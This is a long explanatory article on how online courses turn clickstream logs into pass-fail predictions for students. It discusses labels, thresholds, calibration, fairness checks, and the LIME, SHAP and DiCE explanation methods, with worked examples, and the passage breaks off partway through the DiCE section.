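# Explaining automated pass-fail predictions to students and instructors in online courses

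## How course logs become a pass-fail prediction

Online courses keep a time-stamped record, called a clickstream, of what each student does, including which videos they play, where they pause and which quizzes they submit. Researchers have spent more than a decade training models on clickstreams to predict who will pass a course and who will fail or drop out, and universities now run such models on live courses. Much of the research concerns massive open online courses (MOOCs), which usually admit anyone. Most people who enrol in them don't finish. In *MOOC Dropout Prediction*, Nagrecha, Dillon and Chawla (2017) studied a fairly typical MOOC, a 2015 introductory statistics course that 1,941 of 14,809 participants (13.1%) finished.

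A prediction alone gives an instructor little to work with. Nagrecha and colleagues observed that researchers had put a lot of effort into predicting *who* would drop out, but nearly everything known about *why* came from exit surveys. Explaining a prediction means tracing it back to the parts of the student's record that produced it, in a form that a student or instructor can understand and use. Each step from logged clicks to prediction limits what an explanation can refer to, so it helps to understand those steps first.

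### From clicks to features

*Evaluating the Explainers* (Swamy, Krco and colleagues, 2022) represents each interaction as a triple (t, a, o) of a timestamp, an action and a learning object. The actions for videos are load, play, pause, stop, seek and change speed, and the only action for quizzes is submit. A student's clickstream is the sequence of their triples in time order.

Real log files are messier because they can also record instructors' activity, which someone has to remove before counting anything. *Which CS1 Students Will Fail?* (Phiri, Chaibela and colleagues, 2026) includes two sample rows from the log of a first-year computing course that ran on Moodle, an open-source course platform. Each row has a time, a user, a course, a component, an event name, a description and an IP address. Both rows record the instructor, first viewing the course page and then the log report itself.

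Most models need the same set of numbers for every student, so the next step is to boil the events down into features. Swamy and colleagues compute 42 of them per student per week, in four groups:

- Regularity (3 features) covers study habits, such as whether the hourly pattern of activity repeats from day to day.
- Engagement (13) covers the amount and timing of work, such as the number of sessions or the clicks on problems.
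- Video control (22) covers how the student handles videos, for instance the share of available videos watched or replayed.
- Participation (4) compares activity with the course schedule, for instance how many of this week's videos the student has seen.

A ten-week course therefore yields 420 numbers per student. The team rescales each feature to between 0 and 1 and fills any gap with the lowest possible value. Filling gaps this way is routine, but a zero can then mean either that the student did very little or that there is no data, and later calculations cannot distinguish the two.

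*Student Success Prediction in MOOCs*, a 2017 survey, credits Kloft and colleagues with a foundational 2014 model built on simple event counts. Later work widely copied their method of appending each week's features to those of earlier weeks, probably because nearly all MOOCs come in weekly modules. The survey also cites a 2008 study by Ramos and Yudko in which the number of page hits predicted final grades better than discussion posts or quiz scores did. Even so, page hits accounted for only 7% to 26% of the variance in grades. An explanation based on clicks leaves out other things that can affect grades, such as a sick child or a strong background in algebra.

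### What counts as failing

To train a model, someone must also label each past student with the correct outcome. Models described as predicting which students are "at risk" use different outcomes as labels. Swamy and colleagues use passing or failing the course. Phiri and colleagues count a student as failing if the final exam score is below 45%. Lê, Abel and Laforge (2026), in *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?*, count both withdrawals and fails as unsuccessful, which covers 52.8% of the 32,593 enrolments in their public data from the Open University in Britain. In the model that ships with Moodle, described in *Students at risk of dropping out*, students count as having dropped out if they show no activity in the last quarter of the course. If the site tracks course completion, the model uses that instead.

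A student who works until the last day and then fails the exam counts as a failure in Phiri's data but, by Moodle's default, not as a dropout. A student who learns what they came for and leaves in week six counts as a dropout even though nothing went wrong. An explanation of a "risk" score therefore explains the risk of whichever outcome the label records.

Researchers also choose which students to leave out. Many people enrol in a MOOC and leave after two videos, and their failure is easy to predict. Swamy and colleagues ran a simple model on grades from the first two weeks and removed every student it rated more than 99% likely to fail. This reduced the number of students across their five courses from 75,992 to 19,805. Their later findings about explanations therefore apply to students who stayed for a while.

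They then trained the main model for each course on 80% of its remaining students and tested it on the other 20%, with the same proportion of passes in both groups. They tested it on separate students because a model can fit the quirks of the students it learned from. A live system cannot split a current class this way because no one in it has an outcome yet. It has to learn from earlier runs of the course, so its predictions rely on this year's students and materials being similar to those in earlier years.

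### From features to a probability

Logistic regression is the simplest model in common use. It multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and converts the total into a probability. The total is the log-odds of passing, the logarithm of the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. Zero means even chances, and the conversion is

probability of passing = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)).

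An invented course with three features will serve as the running example. Quizzes attempted (q), regularity of study (r) and videos watched (v) each run from 0 to 1, and they cover the opening weeks, so that there is still time to act. The model is

log-odds of passing = −3 + 4q + 2r + v.

The class average is q = 0.6, r = 0.5 and v = 0.6. The sum is −3 + 2.4 + 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.0, which gives a 73% chance of passing. The example student took few quizzes (q = 0.3), kept slightly irregular hours (r = 0.4) and watched more video than most of the class (v = 0.8). The sum for this student is −3 + 1.2 + 0.8 + 0.8 = −0.2, which gives a 45% chance of passing.

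Someone has to choose a threshold to turn the probability of passing into a pass-fail prediction. With a threshold of 50%, the model predicts that the example student will fail. That prediction is a flag if an instructor sees it or if it triggers an email. A college that flags only students with less than a 40% chance of passing would not flag this student, even though the predicted probability is the same.

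Where to put the threshold depends on how many false alarms people will tolerate. Phiri and colleagues estimate that flagging everyone with at least a 40% risk of failing would catch about 92% of those who do fail, with about half of the flags wrong. Waiting for a 65% risk would catch about 81%, with roughly three flags in ten wrong. (Their test set held around 85 students, so a handful of people could shift these figures noticeably.)

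Swamy and colleagues use a more elaborate model, a bidirectional long short-term memory network (BiLSTM). It is a recurrent neural network, which means it processes the weeks in sequence. At each week, it combines that week's 42 features with a set of numbers carried over from the week before. Learned "gates" control how much old information it keeps and how much new information it adds. Because the network is bidirectional, it also makes a second pass from the last available week back to the first. It then merges the two passes, and a final unit converts the result into a probability of passing, using the same S-shaped function as logistic regression.

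The advantage of such a network is that a quiet week can affect the prediction differently after steady work than after three other quiet weeks, without anyone having to write a feature for that pattern. But no single weight corresponds to "quizzes attempted". The layer sizes in Swamy's network imply tens of thousands of weights, and a feature's influence depends on all the other features. The network is therefore a black-box model, meaning its calculation is too complex for a person to follow.

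### Early weeks and whole courses

In their two main experiments, Swamy and colleagues gave the network the log of the entire course. On one signal-processing course it reached a balanced accuracy of 93.9%, which is the average of its accuracy on passing students and its accuracy on failing students. Using the full log suits comparisons of explanation methods, and it may help an instructor redesign next year's course, but the prediction arrives too late to help the students who were in the class. Helping them requires a prediction from an early week, and early predictions are much less accurate.

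Lê and colleagues measured how much weaker predictions are earlier in a course. They trained separate models on the data available at the end of each of the first eight weeks and scored them by AUC. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen successful student above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so guessing gives 0.5. Their best model scored 0.715 on day 7, 0.740 on day 14, 0.785 on day 21 and 0.860 on day 56.

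These figures are lower than many readers of the literature would expect, partly because Lê and colleagues strictly excluded later data. For a prediction on day 14, they deleted every later record from every table before computing totals. It is easy to include later data by mistake, for example by summing clicks over the whole course before filtering, or by joining in a table of assignments that includes later submissions. When they deliberately included later data, one model's day-7 AUC rose from 0.715 to 0.967, and leaked assessment records alone were enough to reach 0.962. An early prediction that performs suspiciously well quite likely relies on later data.

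This mistake appears in current work, including a model that Phiri and colleagues present as a warning by the fifth week. Its main input comes from early in the course and is a weighted average of the first three quizzes and the first test, with the test counting for 55%. But their Moodle features, a flag for whether the student ever appears in the log and a count of active days, cover the full course and so include activity from after week five. The effect on accuracy is probably modest here, since adding demographics and Moodle activity to the early scores raised the cross-validated AUC only from 0.724 to 0.740. Still, an instructor using the model in week five would not get the accuracy of the full model.

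Explanations also change with the timing of the prediction. Lê and colleagues used the Open University data to train the type of model that performed best at day 56. When they trained it at day 7, total clicks accounted for about 57% of the measured importance. At day 56, the average assessment score accounted for about 62%. A student who asks for reasons will mostly hear about activity in week one and marks in week eight. The prediction can change too. Nagrecha and colleagues, who retrained their models weekly, show a student who was predicted to complete the course by the first week's model and to drop out by the second week's.

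### Kinds of explanation

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after the model is trained, such as LIME, SHAP or a counterfactual method. An intrinsic explanation comes from the structure of a model designed to be interpretable. The example model allows an intrinsic explanation because its weights of 4, 2 and 1 are visible, but for the BiLSTM, post-hoc methods are almost the only option. Swamy (2025), in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, argues for moving from post-hoc methods to interpretable designs, after finding that post-hoc methods gave conflicting explanations for the same students and models.

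A local explanation covers one student's prediction, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all students. Nagrecha and colleagues produced both by plotting how the weights of a logistic regression shifted over three weeks (global) and using LIME to list the features behind a single student's prediction (local). "Quizzes matter most in this model" is a correct global explanation of the example model, but it doesn't show that the example student watches plenty of videos.

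### Who sees the output

The Open University runs one of the longest-standing systems, OU Analyse. According to the *OU Analyse Dashboard* page, it combines demographic data with daily records of online activity, learns from previous runs of each module, and has produced more than 150,000 predictions a year since 2020. Its list of students at risk includes justifications for each prediction. The university describes the prediction as a weekly risk of failing the *next assignment*, which is narrower than failing the course. The predictions go to tutors and student support teams, and only staff can see them. The university has also been developing a dashboard for students, and that work won an internal teaching award in 2025.

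The Student Success System in Brightspace, D2L's commercial course platform, also learns from earlier offerings of a course. UCA's university help page *How does Brightspace Student Success System work?* (2026) describes a weekly "success index" for each learner, based on course access, content access, social learning and assessments. Administrators set the thresholds when they configure the model; SDBOR's *Interpreting the Success Index predictive charts* uses 60% for potential risk and 80% for success as an example. The system is mainly for instructors. D2L describes even the "learner dashboard" as a place for instructors to study individual learners. A separate widget shows instructors up to five at-risk students a week, a limit that may matter more than any threshold in a class of three hundred.

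By default, Moodle's model gives teachers a yes-or-no prediction for each student, with a button for messaging the student. It is unclear how many teachers receive these predictions. Moodle used to ship with a choice of two engines, which Moodle's *Using analytics* lists as a logistic regression and a small neural network. Of the two, only the logistic regression had weights a person could have read. In 2025 the developers removed it from the standard package because the software library behind it had been abandoned. In the ticket for the change, Moodle's *Remove mlbackend_php plugin from core*, a developer doubted that many sites used it. According to Moodle's *Re-enable Analytics on install*, new installations now start with analytics switched off until an administrator sets up the neural network.

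Fewer of these examples show students their own risk. The Open University of Catalonia (UOC) has piloted a system that does since 2019. According to UOC (2023), after each graded activity the system predicts the minimum grade the student needs on the next one in order to pass, and shows the level of risk as a traffic light in the student's personal area.

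## Checking the prediction before explaining it

An explanation method traces a model's prediction back to the student's record, whether the prediction is right or wrong. In the running example, the explanation accurately shows that the model predicts failure mainly because the student attempted so few quizzes. But the model also gives this student a 45% chance of passing. If the student passes, the instructor will have read a convincing explanation for a failure that didn't happen.

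A worked example from a tutorial shows how easily this can happen. Saqr and López-Pernas, in *Individualized Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, explain one student's predicted grade of 64.9, which is 3.6 points below the average prediction. The output attributes a loss of 2.767 points to infrequent forum posts and 2.324 to irregular ones. Three decimal places look precise. But the software also reports the model's errors on the 57 test students, and they run from 13 points too low to almost 22 points too high. The explanation accounts for a gap of under four points in a prediction that can be off by twenty. (Explanations can also be unstable, changing when someone runs the same method twice, but that is a separate fault.)

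### How many flags are wrong

Suppose a course has 1,000 students, 200 of whom will fail, and the model is right for 80% of each group. It flags 160 of the 200 failing students. It also flags 20% of the 800 passing students, which is another 160. Half of the 320 flags are wrong, even though the balanced accuracy is 80%.

If only 50 students will fail, the same model flags 40 of them along with 190 of the 950 who will pass, so 40 of 230 flags are right, or about one in six. Only the base rate, the share of students who fail, has changed.

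In many MOOCs passing is the rare outcome, which reverses the problem. In the statistics MOOC that Nagrecha and colleagues studied, about 131 of every 1,000 participants finished. A model that is right for 80% of each group would flag 695 of the 869 who don't finish and 26 of the 131 who do, so 96% of the flags would be right. But of the 279 students without a flag, 174 would not finish, so telling an unflagged student "you're on track" would be wrong more often than not.

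Failure rates can also vary widely from year to year within one course. In the computing course that Phiri and colleagues studied, between 20% and 63% of students failed the exam, depending on the year. At a 50% threshold, their model flagged 87% of the failing students and 41% of the passing ones. If those two rates held every year, about 35% of flagged students would fail in the year with the lowest failure rate, and 78% in the year with the highest.

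The same arithmetic can catch errors in published results. Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracy on failing students (here 87%) and on passing students (59%), weighted by the size of each group. About a third of the students in this dataset failed, so overall accuracy should be about 69%. The paper reports 74.7%, which would require more than half of the test students to have failed.

### Whether 45% means 45%

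A model is calibrated if its probabilities match actual pass rates. For example, about 45% of the students it gives a 45% chance of passing should pass. Course staff can check this by grouping past students by their predicted chance and counting how many in each group passed. The table shows invented results for 500 students.

| Predicted chance of passing | Students | Expected passes | Actual passes |
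|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 24 |
| 30% | 100 | 30 | 36 |
| 45% | 100 | 45 | 46 |
| 70% | 100 | 70 | 62 |
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 77 |

This model is overconfident at both ends. Its 45% prediction for the example student is about right, but almost a quarter of the students it gives a very low chance of passing do pass. AUC doesn't detect this because it depends only on how the model ranks students, and the ranking here is fine. The check also needs many students, because with 100 students in a table row, chance can easily change the number who pass by five and sometimes by ten.

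Researchers often give a rare outcome extra weight in training so that the model doesn't predict the common one for everybody, but this makes calibration worse. Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021), in *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, did this when predicting which students at a large US university would not return after a year. About 17% of the residential students left, but the weighting made leaving count as much in training as staying, so a score of 50% from such a model corresponds to a real risk of roughly 17%. The scores still rank students sensibly, and a statistician can convert them back to real risks, but nobody should show them to students as percentages. Phiri and colleagues also balanced their training data, so the "40% risk" score in their thresholds probably overstates the chance of failing.

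### Which students, and which year

Published accuracy depends heavily on which students are included in the data. Swamy and colleagues left out students who were nearly certain to fail, about three-quarters of the total. Suppose a model is right about 99% of the removed students and 80% of the rest. Its accuracy is then 94% on everyone and 80% on the students who remain. Both figures are correct, but the 94% mostly reflects people who left after a couple of videos, and an instructor rarely needs a model to spot them.

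Some exclusions depend on information that a live system wouldn't have. *Early Prediction of Student Performance Using Bayesian Updating with Informative Priors* (Schwerter, Krivošija and colleagues, 2026) covers two successive years of a first-year mathematics course taught through lectures and online exercises at a German university. In the first year 636 students took part, but the analysis includes only the 307 who took the exam on the first of its two dates, and nobody knows in week 3 which students those will be. The researchers acknowledge that the students they left out may be at higher risk.

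A model also has to be tested on students who take the course in a later year. Holding back a random fifth of this year's students tests it on people who took the same quizzes in the same circumstances as those it was trained on. Phiri and colleagues pooled four years of students and tested on a held-out 30% of them. The average score on the first test, which makes up 55% of their main feature, was 52.5% in the first of those years and 13.3% in the third, during the pandemic. A score of 40% was therefore below average in the first year but far above it in the third. A model trained only on the first year would have given wrong predictions for most students in the third, and a test on pooled years can't show this.

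In *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis*, Gardner, Brooks and Baker (2019) trained five types of model on all the earlier runs of each of 44 MOOCs. They then used data from the first three weeks of each course's latest run to predict who would drop out. The average AUC ranged from 0.56, barely better than guessing, to 0.72.

Recent results for the early weeks of university courses are somewhat better, including Lê and colleagues' AUCs of 0.74 to 0.79 in weeks 2 and 3. In the German mathematics course, Schwerter and colleagues defined "at risk" as a grade of 3.3 or worse, which covered about half the class, so guessing would be right about half the time. In the first year, their logistic regression peaked at 73% accuracy, in week 6. For the second year, they started from the first year's estimated weights and adjusted them to the new data. Accuracy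 was close to 75% by week 3 or 4, and the model identified over 80% of the at-risk students.

That 75% is probably optimistic for live use, because the second-year models learned from the exam results of three-quarters of the second-year students, and no instructor has those results in week 3. The paper also reports that the carried-over weights reduced misclassifications by 22% in week 3, but that is only about six fewer errors among about 80 test students. By week 10, most versions of the carried-over weights made accuracy worse. Instructors can expect roughly a quarter of early predictions to be wrong.

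### Confident errors

The example student, at 45%, is close to the threshold, so an instructor can treat the prediction as little better than a coin toss. But a model can also be wrong when it is confident. In *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident*, Galici, Käser and colleagues (2022) looked for these confident errors, which they called "unknown unknowns". They counted a prediction as confident if the estimated risk of failing was at least 75% or at most 25%.

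Their invented example shows how such an error arises. A mathematics model learns mostly from students who already know the material, and among them, spending little time on videos is associated with passing. A new student spends little time on videos because they are struggling. The model confidently predicts a pass, so the teaching team doesn't step in, and the student fails. An explanation of the prediction would list the low video time as a point in the student's favour.

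The team then tested a BiLSTM and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on three MOOCs and three flipped courses, in which students study online before class. Confident but wrong predictions affected about 2% of students in a signal-processing MOOC (more than 300 people) and 4% in a MOOC on water treatment (roughly 100). Results were worse for the flipped courses, probably because the logs covered only the preparation for class. In those courses, the BiLSTM made more confident errors than uncertain predictions, while the random forest's predictions were more often uncertain. The two models had similar accuracy, so a college could not have chosen between them on accuracy alone.

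In the MOOCs, confident but wrong predictions were associated with working ahead of schedule. Galici and colleagues suggest that some of the students who worked ahead were keen and others were just looking around, but the click data doesn't show which were which.

They also asked 112 education researchers how they would feel about a model that came with warnings about possible confident errors. Most said the warnings would make them more confident in using it. I would not rely on that result, because the mock-up assumed that software can tell which confident predictions are wrong.

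The researchers argue that a second model could not check the prediction well, because any information it had would be better used to improve the first model.

Explanations are more useful here when applied to past students whose results are known. Saqr and López-Pernas describe an earlier study in which they used local explanations to find out why a model had wrongly predicted some students to be high or low achievers. If low video time keeps appearing in the explanations of past false alarms, for instance, those students may have already known the material, and the college could start asking about prior knowledge at enrolment.

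### Errors that differ between groups

A model can be accurate on average and much worse for some students. Slicing analysis checks for this by computing performance separately for each group. Gardner and colleagues proposed a measure for it called ABROCA, which builds on the ROC curve. For every possible threshold, this curve plots the share of failing students the model flags against the share of passing students it flags by mistake. The area under the curve is the AUC. Two groups can have the same AUC while the model serves one better at low thresholds and the other better at high ones, so that the differences cancel out. ABROCA adds up the gap between the two curves regardless of which is higher:

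ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC₁(x) − ROC₂(x)| dx,

where x is the share of passing students flagged by mistake. Zero means identical curves.

Gardner and colleagues compared men and women in the 44 MOOCs, inferring gender from first names. Average ABROCA ranged from 0.018 to 0.035 across the models. The most accurate model, a decision tree, had a lower ABROCA (0.028) than the neural network (0.035), so a more accurate model was not necessarily less fair. The model with the lowest ABROCA had an AUC of 0.56, which is close to guessing. Such a model predicts about equally poorly for both groups, so a low ABROCA means little unless the AUC is reasonably high.

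Later work found that ABROCA is easy to misread in small classes. It ignores the direction of each gap, so random noise can only raise it. Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated models that were equally accurate for both groups. The median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 test students, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. Gardner's test data averaged about 25,000 students per course, so noise matters less there, but a single university course could easily show 0.08 with no bias.

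To remedy this, *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers, 2025) proposes shuffling the group labels many times, recomputing ABROCA each time, and counting how often the shuffled values exceed the real one. For the usual 80% chance of detecting an AUC gap of 0.1, the test needed about 1,000 students in the test set, split equally between groups, and 2,000 were not enough for a gap of 0.05. The chance of detecting a gap also stayed low with 2,000 students when one group or one outcome was much rarer than the other, as is normally the case. A finding of "no significant bias" in a class of 300 is therefore almost no evidence that the model is unbiased. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of models that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly, is among the studies that have adopted the shuffling test.

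A model's behaviour towards different groups is worth comparing, as well as its accuracy for each. *Is Your Model “MADD”?* introduces a measure of how much that behaviour differs between two groups, independent of accuracy, and reports that equal predictive performance did not guarantee fair behaviour.

The largest recorded differences in error rates between student groups come from US models of college success, which use school records and surveys rather than clickstreams. *Inside the Black Box* (Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues, 2023) used a national sample of students who were in tenth grade in 2002 to predict who would earn a bachelor's degree. Among students who did graduate, the model wrongly predicted failure for 21% of Hispanic, 19% of Black, 12% of White and 6% of Asian students. Among those who did not graduate, it wrongly predicted success for 73% of Asian and 65% of White students,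 against 33% of Black and 28% of Hispanic students. The team tried four standard techniques for reducing bias, and some narrowed the gaps but none closed them. Models that use clickstreams may have different error patterns. The paper cites a 2020 study in which every data source except clicks led to more false predictions of failure for at least one minority group.

*Are Algorithms Biased in Education?* (Bird, Castleman and Song, 2023) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about Virginia's community colleges. The researchers checked calibration and found that, among students with low predicted success, Black students succeeded less often than White students with the same score, so the models underestimated Black students' risk. If a college gave tutoring to the lowest scorers, some Black students would lose places to White students at lower risk. But when the researchers compared error rates,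 as earlier studies had, the models seemed to overestimate Black students' risk.

A risk score can mean the same thing in two groups even when the model's error rates differ, because error rates depend on how many students in each group are at high risk. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives every student a failure risk of either 80% or 20%, and flags the students at 80%. In one group of 100, half are at high risk. Ten of those 50 pass, as do 40 of the others, so the model wrongly flags 10 of the 50 passing students (20%). In a second group of 100, only 20 are at high risk. Four of them pass, as do 64 of the others, so the model wrongly flags 4 of the 68 passing students (6%), less than a third of the first group's rate.

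Calibration matters most when a college uses scores to decide who gets scarce tutoring, and false alarms matter most when a flag could discourage or restrict a student. *Algorithms Used by Universities to Predict Student Success May Be Racially Biased*, the American Educational Research Association's summary of the Gándara study, notes that a false prediction of failure could bring extra support or steer a student towards easier courses. The prediction may also change nothing, a possibility researchers have studied in Wisconsin's early warning system for schools.

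### Whether to use demographic features

A model that leaves out race or gender can still be unfair, because other features, such as a student's school, can carry much of the same information. Some researchers therefore argue for including demographic features openly. They argue that past gaps in results reflect real obstacles that future students will also face, so a model without these features may miss students who need help. Yu and colleagues trained models with and without gender, minority status, first-generation status and financial need, then tested them on the latest cohort. Including these features didn't change overall performance and slightly improved fairness, so they favoured including them.

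*Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables*, by contrast, argues against demographic predictors because they make predictions harder to act on, risk reinforcing existing bias, and force people into crude categories. The paper recommends using demographic data to check a model's fairness instead.

The evidence from Virginia on whether taking race into account reduces bias is mixed. Bird and colleagues built two models from the same colleges' records. Taking race into account reduced bias in their model of course completion, with no real loss of performance, but increased it in their model of degree completion. Bias was also more than twice as large among new students as among returning ones, which suggests that a longer academic record may help more than demographic data.

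The case against demographic features is stronger when a model's predictions will be explained to students, because an honest explanation has to mention any such features the model uses. In Phiri's model, paying one's own fees was a risk factor, and a student who hears this can do nothing about it by week six. In Yu's results, demographic features made little difference to accuracy, so a college loses little by leaving them out of the model. It still needs to collect the data to run the checks on group differences.

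## Explaining a black-box prediction after training

LIME, SHAP and counterfactual methods can explain a prediction even when nobody can follow the model's calculation. They feed the model altered copies of a student's record and measure how its predictions change. Because the methods alter the record and summarise the results in different ways, two correct explanations of the same prediction can appear to contradict each other.

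Education papers often describe these methods loosely, so it is safer to take the definitions from the papers that introduced them.

### LIME: a simple model around one student

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) rests on the idea that a complicated model may behave quite simply in the neighbourhood of a single student. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fit a simple model to that neighbourhood and present it as the explanation. For a student, the procedure is:

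1. Generate a few thousand synthetic students by altering the real student's features.
2. Run the black-box model on each one and record the predicted chance of passing.
3. Give each synthetic student a weight, which is larger the closer they are to the real one.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one with a handful of features, to the weighted predictions.
5. Report the simple model's coefficients as attributions.

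In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

Here f is the black-box model, x is the real student, and the sum runs over the synthetic students z. D is a distance, σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance, and Ω(g) penalises models with too many features. The user chooses σ, the number of synthetic students and the number of features to keep. If the user keeps ten of a BiLSTM's 420 inputs, the other 410 get no score, even if some of them affect the network's prediction.

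*Trusting the Explainers* (2022), like Swamy's earlier paper, describes the synthetic students as slightly perturbed copies of the real one. The standard LIME software uses a rougher method by default for tables of numbers, which Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analyzed in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. The software divides each feature into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training students, then builds 5,000 synthetic students by picking a bin at random for every feature. It measures how close a synthetic student is to the real one only by counting the features on which the two fall in different bins.

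*Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) notes that samples drawn this way look more global than local. The weighting that is supposed to compensate for this does so only slightly. With the default σ that Garreau and von Luxburg report, a synthetic student who falls in a different bin on every feature still gets about half the weight of one who matches on every feature.

Binning also changes what LIME's coefficients mean. Without bins, each coefficient is close to the model's slope, which is how fast the prediction rises as a feature rises. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) points out that binning breaks this obvious link. Each coefficient then becomes roughly the average prediction for synthetic students in the real student's bin, minus the average for those in the other three bins.

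Suppose the lowest quarter of the example class attempted 30% of quizzes on average, and everyone else attempted 70%. For the example student, who is in that quarter, LIME's coefficient for quizzes would be 4 × (0.3 − 0.7) = −1.6 in log-odds. With binning switched off, it would be +4. The −1.6 means that being in the lowest quarter lowers the student's prediction, while the +4 means that attempting more quizzes would raise it. Someone who doesn't know whether binning was on could easily misread the coefficient.

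A linear model also has no term for combinations of features. In *Towards Real Interpretability of Student Success Prediction*, Cohausz (2022) tested LIME on artificial students described by 26 yes-or-no features whose effects were known in advance. Two of the features raised the risk of dropping out only when a student had both. LIME listed ten features for each of the 318 students predicted to drop out, but it never listed either of these two.

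The software reports how well the simple model matched the black box, which is worth checking before reading the coefficients. For the student in the tutorial by Saqr and López-Pernas, the fit was 0.41, well short of a perfect match of 1.

### SHAP: averaging over every order

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the gap between the prediction for one student and the average prediction as the payoff.

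Take a black-box model with two features, quizzes and regularity. When neither feature of some student is known, the best guess at the model's output is its average, a 0.2 chance of passing. Knowing only the quizzes raises this to 0.5, knowing only the regularity raises it to 0.3, and knowing both gives 0.9. The credit for each feature depends on which one comes first:

| Order | Quizzes add | Regularity adds |
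|---|---|---|
| Quizzes first | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Regularity first | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The averages are the Shapley values, and they add up to the full gap of 0.7. On their own, the two features would add 0.3 and 0.1, which leaves 0.3 that appears only when both are present. Shapley's rule gives each feature half of this interaction, or 0.15. The output doesn't show the interaction, so a reader could wrongly conclude that good quiz work is worth 0.45 regardless of the student's hours.

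With M features the same rule is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i. The term v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those features come before i. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that write an explanation as a sum of feature contributions, only this one has three properties. The contributions add up exactly to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model makes that feature matter more.

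Averaging over orders visibly changes results for real students. Saqr and López-Pernas also used the break-down method, which adds features in a single order. In one order, their student's frequent course views added 0.435 points to the predicted grade, and in another they subtracted 0.355. SHAP's average over orders was −0.473.

The tutorial's text wrongly lists the SHAP value for course views as +0.44, a figure left over from the break-down output, so a factor that lowered the prediction appears to have raised it. Readers can catch such mistakes by adding up the contributions. The values in the text give a grade of 64.62, while the printed SHAP averages give 64.87, the grade the model predicted.

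Rohani, Gal and colleagues (2023) make a different slip in *Early Prediction of Student Performance in a Health Data Science MOOC*. They define v(S) as the model's performance when it uses the features in S. That would measure how much each feature improves accuracy across the whole class, but it wouldn't explain why the model flagged a particular student.

### KernelSHAP and the choice of background students

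Three features have 8 subsets, but 420 features have more than 10¹²⁶, so nobody can compute the formula directly for Swamy's network. KernelSHAP gets around this with a regression. Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are also the solution to a weighted linear regression much like LIME's, in which a subset S gets the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|) ],

where C(M, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. Subsets with almost no features or almost all of them get the most weight. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, explain that most of the other subsets hardly affect the answer, so the software can sample subsets according to their weights.

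There is also a practical problem with "knowing only the quizzes", because most models can't take a record with blanks in it. KernelSHAP fills the blanks from a group of other students, called the background. It keeps the student's own values for the features in S, copies the rest from a background student, runs the model, and averages the result over all K background students:

v(S) = (1/K) Σₖ f(x's values for S, background student k's values for the rest).

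For a linear model with independent features, the calculation reduces to weight × (student's value − background average). This formula gives different results for different backgrounds when applied to the log-odds of the example student (q = 0.3, r = 0.4, v = 0.8). The averages for passing and failing students are invented, but they are consistent with the class average if 60% pass.

| Background (average q, r, v) | Quizzes | Regularity | Videos |
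|---|---|---|---|
| Whole class (0.6, 0.5, 0.6) | −1.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Students who passed (0.8, 0.6, 0.8) | −2.0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Students who failed (0.3, 0.35, 0.3) | 0 | +0.1 | +0.5 |

Each row is correct. The student's few quizzes explain most of the low prediction when the student is compared with the whole class, but none of it when compared with students who failed, because those students attempted just as few. An explanation such as "quizzes: −1.2" is therefore incomplete unless it names the comparison group. I'd use the whole class by default, or the students who passed if the question is how this student differs from them.

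Aas and colleagues point out that SHAP explains the gap between a student's prediction and the average prediction for everyone in the background data, while LIME's baseline is an average over similar students.

An explanation also needs to include the scale of the contributions. In log-odds, the whole-class contributions move the student's prediction from 1.0 to −0.2. Recomputed as probabilities, with a single average student as the background, the contributions are about −28, −4 and +4 percentage points, which move the prediction from 73% to 45%. Most instructors will find the percentages easier to understand, but the "weight × difference" formula holds only for log-odds.

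### DiCE: the nearest students who would pass

Attributions divide a student's current prediction among the input features. A counterfactual explanation instead gives a similar record that receives a different prediction. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) defines it as an altered instance x′ for which the model's output changes, as close as possible to the original and preferably differing in only a few features.

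There are usually many such records, and the nearest one may be useless to the student. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore generate several at once. Their method, DiCE, searches for k altered records c₁ to cₖ that minimise

(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K).

The three terms pull in different directions:

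- yloss is a penalty that shrinks as the prediction moves towards the desired outcome y.
- dist measures how far each altered record is from the student's own. For numerical features, it divides each change by how much that feature typically varies, so that a change in clicks and a change in quiz share are comparable.
- det(K) rewards variety. K is a table whose entries are 1/(1 + the distance between two of the altered records). For two identical records the determinant is 0, and for two records a distance of 1 apart it is 0.75.

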